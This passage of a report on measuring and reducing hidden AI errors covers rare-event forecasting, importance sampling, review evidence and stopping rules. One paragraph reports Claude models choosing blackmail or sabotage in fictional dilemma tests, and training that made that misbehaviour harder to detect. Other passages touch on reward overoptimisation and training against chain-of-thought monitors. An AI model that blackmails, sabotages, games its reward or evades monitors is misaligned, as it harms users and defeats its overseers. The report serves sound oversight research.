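Good-Turing and the worst-case bound cover error types that nobody has named. A developer that already knows which failure it is worried about can learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely the model is to fail on it, even if the model hasn't failed yet.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for failures such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. For each test prompt, they measure p, the probability that the model's output shows the behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

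ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line

ln(share of prompts scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in n would exceed. The probability that corresponds to that score is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 triggers a failure once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 triggers one once in 10,000 tries. The exponent of ten has been multiplied by two thirds, from −6 to −4. It should then be about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts would trigger a failure on about 1.7% of tries.

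The method assumes that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, and that the ten highest test scores are far enough into that tail. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the two distributions differ, and they note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt to it.

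They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

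Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs per prompt and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

A different method estimates how often a model fails on a single prompt. Measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10% would take about 100 billion ordinary outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train an altered copy of the model to fail often. They sample N outputs from the copy, and the more the copy exaggerates a failure's probability, the less that failure counts:

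estimated failure probability = (1 ÷ N) × sum over failures of p(y) ÷ q(y)

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of producing output y, and q(y) is the copy's. If 13 of 128 outputs from the copy are failures, and the original is 100 million times less likely to produce each failure, the estimate is 13 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 128, or about one in a billion.

This method doesn't assume any shape for the tail, but it requires the copy to produce every important kind of failure in roughly the same proportions as the original model. If half of the original's failures come from a route that the copy almost never takes, most estimates will be about half the true value, and the sampled outputs won't reveal the gap. Yang and colleagues penalise the copy during training for diverging too far from the original, but they acknowledge that this can't recover routes that the training signal misses.

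They tested it mainly by estimating the probability that a chosen word appears in a short text, because they could calculate the true probability separately. For 60 such events in GPT-2 Small, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, they drew 128 outputs per estimate after training the copy. The 95th percentile of the error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, so for a typical event about 95% of estimates were within a factor of 15 of the true probability. For the more common of these events, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of ordinary sampling, even including the time to train the copy.

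When three chosen words had to appear in any order, the advantage was much smaller, only 11 times for the rarest event tested. For the more common combinations, ordinary sampling took less compute. GPT-2 Small is also tiny by current standards, and errors were larger on Gemma-2, a model about twenty times its size.

Both methods need a judge that can recognise the failure. A keyword search or a test for a chosen word recognises its target perfectly, but neither could recognise a persuasive wrong answer. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, the estimate halves, which hardly matters when the method may be off by a factor of ten. But if the judge accepts every error of a certain kind, both methods would estimate the probability of that kind of error as zero.

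False alarms can distort the estimate even more when failures are rare. Suppose the judge mistakes a correct answer for a failure, and the altered copy and the original model were equally likely to give that answer. The answer has a weight of one, so in a sample of 128 it alone would raise the estimated failure probability to about 0.8%, even if the true probability were one in a billion.

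## Deciding when reviewers' findings no longer inform

After several rounds of review and training, a developer has to decide whether to continue. To do so, they need to know whether another round would still improve the model, and whether a review that finds no errors is still evidence that the model is good.

Reviewers' findings can become a poor measure of the error rate before or after further rounds of training stop lowering it. In the transfer version of the earlier example, the model makes about 3.8 errors per thousand outputs after three rounds, and a review of 300 outputs would find no errors almost four times in five. A clean review is weak evidence by then, but another round would still remove nearly half of the hard errors. If reviewers catch nearly every error but training introduces as many errors as it removes, their findings still measure the error rate well, although more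 rounds won't lower it.

### What a clean review is worth

If a model makes errors in a share q of its outputs and reviewers catch each error with probability d, a review of n outputs finds nothing with probability

(1 − qd)ⁿ

If reviewers raise no false alarms, an error-free model always passes. A clean review therefore favours an error-free model over this one by 1 ÷ (1 − qd)ⁿ to 1. The table shows these odds for an error rate of 1.5% and a review of 300 outputs.

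| Catch rate | Chance of a clean review | Odds in favour of an error-free model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 37 to 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 10 to 1 |
| 13% | 56% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1% | 96% | 1.05 to 1 |

The 13% row matches the example after three rounds of selective removal. After a clean review, a developer who initially thought the model was equally likely to have errors or be error-free should be 64% confident that it is error-free. With a catch rate of 80%, the developer could be 97% confident. A developer who used the 66% catch rate from before training would calculate odds of 20 to 1 that the model is error-free and be far too confident.

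A test that only weakly separates good models from bad ones helps even less when good models are rare. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives the example of a test that good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones. If 1% of models are good, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being good.

At a catch rate of 13%, about six clean reviews provide as much evidence as one at 80%. This assumes that the developer knows the catch rate. If it instead thinks the rate is equally likely to be 80% or zero, one clean review gives odds of 1.9 to 1. Further clean reviews can never raise the odds above 2 to 1, because a model whose errors reviewers never recognise would pass them all. Using the average catch rate of 40% would wrongly give 6 to 1 after one review, and the odds would keep growing. Once the odds are close to 2 to 1, the developer can learn more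 only by measuring the catch rate or using a different check.

Epidemiologists use a similar calculation to decide whether a disease has been eliminated. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to polio in Nigeria. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so doctors miss most infections, though laboratories can find the virus in sewage. By mid-2016, nobody in Nigeria had detected wild poliovirus for 23 months. The model gives an 85% probability that the country was free of it at that point, but the virus then turned up in Borno state. By 2020, when officials certified that transmission had stopped, the probability was 98%.

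An outcome with a 15% chance isn't surprising, so the 85% figure may have been right. An earlier study fared worse. It concluded that if the virus was still circulating, there was a more than 99% chance that someone would detect a case by the end of 2015, but nobody did. Nightingale and colleagues point out that the earlier study made only a crude allowance for imperfect surveillance and left out the sewage samples.

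A clean review also means less if it follows a failed one. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider a nuclear reactor's protection system that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Starting with no opinion about the failure rate, they require 4,602 demands in a row without a failure for 99% confidence. An early failure suggests poor quality, so if the system fails on the 1,000th demand and engineers fix the fault, it needs another 5,635 demands without a failure, or 6,634 if it fails on the first. Repeating the original test after each failure isn't safe, since even a bad system will eventually pass.

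These numbers assume that testers notice every failure and that repairs don't make the system worse. If testers caught only 13% of failures, the first test would need about 35,000 outputs instead of 4,602. Clean outputs from before the latest retraining don't count towards the total.

### Whether another round would pay for itself

Proofreaders have a similar decision to make. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, gives a rule for texts in which some misprints are harder to spot than others. Stop when

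errors the next reading would catch ≤ cost of a reading ÷ cost of a missed error

Suppose a round of review and training costs $50,000, each error costs users $20, and the model will produce a million outputs. A round then has to prevent at least 2,500 errors to cover its cost. In the example, the third round prevents about 4,200 and a fourth would prevent about 2,000, so the developer should stop after three.

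Reviewers' findings are the right guide to a round's benefit under selective removal, because they equal the number of errors that the round removes. They overstate the benefit if there is substitution and understate it if there is transfer. But a developer who follows the rule stops while the model still makes about 15,000 errors per million outputs, so a decision to stop paying the same reviewers doesn't show that the model is good.

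In one of Tierney's calculations, applying an average catch rate of 90% to every misprint understated the number left after four readings by a factor of 22.

The best evidence on repeated rounds of preference training comes from a simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). The study used a large reward model in place of human reviewers and trained a small language model on its preferences over four rounds. For most methods, gains shrank after the third round. A little *overoptimisation*, in which a model earns more reward without getting better, remained after the fourth. Models that had overoptimised badly were hard to recover by further training. Restarting each round from the original model and training the reward model on the preferences from every round was more reliable.

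The simulation's stand-in reviewer also defined what counted as good, so it couldn't make mistakes. Wolf and colleagues therefore show that returns can diminish even when the reviewer is always right, but their results don't show what happens to errors that reviewers accept.

### Four warning signs

Each signal in this table can mean that findings have become a poor guide, but it can also have a more ordinary cause.

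| Signal | What it may mean | What else could cause it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings fall, but the audit's error rate stays flat | Training removes few hidden errors, or adds new ones | Reviewers are less careful, or the audit is too small to show an improvement | Check review time and enlarge the audit. If the rate is still flat, change the detector or address causes |
| Reviewers catch fewer realistic planted errors | The model's errors have become harder to notice | Errors are rarer, reviewers are tired, or the new planted errors are too hard | Retest with older planted errors. Then restore attention, or add time and tools |
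| Findings repeatedly miss the forecast | Too high: hard or new errors. Too low: more missed errors, or transfer | Different prompts, reviewers or guidelines | Review old and new versions together, then refit the curve or drop it |
| An independent check finds more errors than reviewers do in the same outputs | Reviewers have a blind spot | The check raises false alarms or applies a stricter standard | Have experts settle disagreements. If the errors are real, base the estimate on the check |

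Anthropic has reported a case much like the first row. Its Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in a test made of fictional ethical dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that training models on similar dilemmas reduced measured misbehaviour on the test but didn't improve scores on automated audits kept out of training. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. The tests were automated, so the case doesn't measure human catch rates, but a developer that looked only at the dilemma test would have seen steady progress.

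For the second row, the developer should keep some old planted errors alongside the new ones. If reviewers also catch fewer of the old ones, the reviewers have changed. If they catch as many old ones as before, the new errors are probably harder.

Reviewers can start missing a larger share of errors simply because errors have become rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who were looking for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of them on average. The majority vote of seven students missed slightly more, because most students tended to miss the same cells. In the example, the share of outputs with errors falls from 10% to 1.5%, so reviewers might catch a smaller share of the errors even if the errors themselves hadn't changed.

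Epping and colleagues then tried remedies on a commercial labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. People got feedback on the right answer for some images. When half of those images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and correcting people's shared tendency to guess too low, cut misses in the combined labels from 28% to about 9%. A developer could likewise give reviewers feedback on a batch in which errors are common. The developer should measure the catch rate separately, with errors at their usual frequency, because planting many errors may make reviewers more alert than usual.

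If reviewers' findings differ from the forecast, the developer should first check the log, since a change in prompts or guidelines is easy to rule out. The Tandem releases showed that a stable forecast should not reassure the developer.

### Should training continue on an imperfect signal?

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) makes a cautious case for continuing to train against monitors. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the argument covers any imperfect measure of good behaviour. Almost all training for good behaviour uses such measures, including human ratings, and according to the essay, this training has made today's models mostly helpful and honest. The essay concludes that developers should choose which signals to train on and which to keep for evaluation.

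The essay accepts the objection that such training also rewards bad behaviour the signal can't detect. It cites the researcher John Wentworth, who for that reason opposes even training on ratings of outputs. It replies that several different signals are harder to fool together than one, and that developers have better ways to respond to a detected problem than penalising it. For example, they can work out which general principle the model broke and train on that principle.

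This disagreement depends largely on whether the signals share blind spots. An answer that satisfies a general reader, a citation checker and a pharmacist is more likely to be right than one that satisfies three general readers. The case for continuing is also much stronger if the developer still has an independent check. Developers can lose such a check by accidentally training on a held-out signal, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out.

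Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* that developers should fix the weakness behind an error instead of only the error itself. Their example is a car with an automated driving system that hit a parked fire engine in 2023, followed by a similar failure beside a parked school bus in 2025. They think engineers fixed the first case without teaching the system to stop for public service vehicles in general. The example is more illustration than evidence, because they infer the fix from a lack of later reports, and the second incident was apparently a test with child-sized dummies.

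They also offer a mathematical model. Suppose a system fails in M equally common scenarios, which fall into K equal groups with a shared cause. Each round reveals one scenario at random. Fixing that scenario succeeds with probability p, and fixing its whole group succeeds with probability g. The expected numbers of rounds to fix everything are

one at a time: (M ÷ p) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

by group: (K ÷ g) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

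If 1,000 scenarios fall into 100 groups, and an attempt to fix one scenario succeeds 50% of the time while an attempt to fix a whole group succeeds 10% of the time, fixing every scenario takes about 15,000 rounds one at a time and 5,200 by group. When scenarios are fixed one at a time, the last one alone takes 2,000 rounds on average. Fixing by group would still be faster if only 4% of attempts succeeded.

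The model assumes that the developer notices every failure it encounters. Hidden errors strengthen the argument, because a developer that fixes errors one at a time never gets to them. A group fix can remove one if reviewers notice another error in the same group, but only if the errors share a cause. Chang and colleagues accept that patching may be enough when the possible errors are few or have little in common, and that urgent failures need an immediate fix.

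### Comparing the other actions

**More time or tools.** *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up lines of a company's accounts while checking a draft. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. More lookups presumably helped so much because they showed the true figures. Extra time may help less without such a source, and people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in the summaries described earlier. In the experiment, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so full checking saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

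A new detector has to catch errors that the old one can't. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges were poor at noticing missing information in clinical notes. Five kinds of fix, including rewording the prompt and taking more votes, didn't make detection usable, and switching to another family of models didn't remove the weakness. In a separate study that the paper cites, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages, but they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

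*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance, makes a similar distinction. When AI caught every error of the types it could detect, AI-only review met the target for payment errors in 21 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI didn't flag, raised the number to 27.

**Addressing causes.** When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of refusing to misbehave, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas reduced misbehaviour just as much and led to better results on a broader audit. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports, from toy experiments with small models, that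 teaching reasons generalises better. A model that invents citations because it doesn't know the sources may need something else, such as access to a library.

A developer can restrict a model's use by declining risky tasks or sending the outputs from those tasks to a person, and this takes effect immediately. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

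### One decision with costs

Suppose the example's model, after three rounds of selective removal, will produce a million outputs before the developer replaces it. Each output is worth $1 to users, and the model will make about 15,220 errors. The costs and effects below are invented:

- Stopping means releasing the model as it is.
- Another round with the same reviewers costs $50,000.
- A round with more time and tools costs $90,000 and raises the catch rate for hard errors from 10% to 30%.
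- A round with a different detector costs $150,000 and raises that rate to 60%.
- Training aimed at causes costs $70,000 and removes 40% of all errors.
- Declining a fifth of the tasks loses $200,000 of value and avoids half of the errors.

The last three columns give the cost of each action plus the harm from the remaining errors, in thousands of dollars.

| Action | Errors left | $2 per error | $20 per error | $100 per error |
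|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 15,220 | 30 | 304 | 1,522 |
| Continue as before | 13,250 | 77 | 315 | 1,375 |
| More time and tools | 10,330 | 111 | 297 | 1,123 |
| Different detector | 5,960 | 162 | 269 | 746 |
| Address causes | 9,130 | 88 | 253 | 983 |
| Restrict use | 7,610 | 215 | 352 | 961 |

Stopping is cheapest if an error costs less than about $11.50, addressing causes is cheapest between about $11.50 and $25, and using a different detector is cheapest above that. Continuing as before is never cheapest.

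At $20 per error, the choice between addressing causes and changing the detector depends on how sure the developer is that the new training will work. If the training removed no errors, the total cost would be $374,000. The developer would need to be at least 86% confident of the 40% reduction to prefer the training to changing the detector.

The estimate of remaining errors matters even more. A developer that trusted the Goel-Okumoto curve would expect about 1,200 errors, or $24,000 of harm at $20 each, and would stop. The real harm would be $304,000. An audit of 300 outputs would correct most of that underestimate but might not show which action is cheapest. Stopping is cheapest at the lower end of the audit's range, about 4 errors per thousand, and using a different detector is cheapest at the upper end, about 34. A larger audit could therefore be worth paying for before the developer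 takes any of these actions.

### What a stopping rule can't settle

How many errors are acceptable depends on the harm they do. Ignoring the cost of review, a model is worth using only if

error rate < value of an output ÷ harm of one error

If an output is worth $1, the highest tolerable rate is 5% for errors that cost $20, 1% for errors that cost $100 and 0.01% for errors that cost $10,000. A developer should therefore set a separate limit for each level of severity. To support a claim that the error rate is within the 0.01% limit, it needs about 30,000 outputs with no errors found if its check catches every error, or 230,000 if its reviewers catch 13% of errors. Testing can hardly show that the most serious errors are rare enough, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises this difficulty.

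A low error rate also doesn't limit total harm if use grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

Passing a test also does not guarantee a long period without failures. Littlewood and Wright point out that being 99% sure of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that the rate is higher, possibly much higher. Under their starting assumptions, a system that has just handled 4,602 demands without a failure has only about an even chance of handling the next 4,602 without one.

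If every available check misses a type of error, the developer cannot use any rule to determine whether the model makes it. The developer can still limit the damage by keeping people in charge of decisions where one unnoticed error would be disastrous.

Deciding whose losses to count is also a judgement. The cost table adds the developer's spending to the harm users suffer, as if one person bore both. A developer that counted only its own spending would stop training and release the model at any of the three levels of harm.
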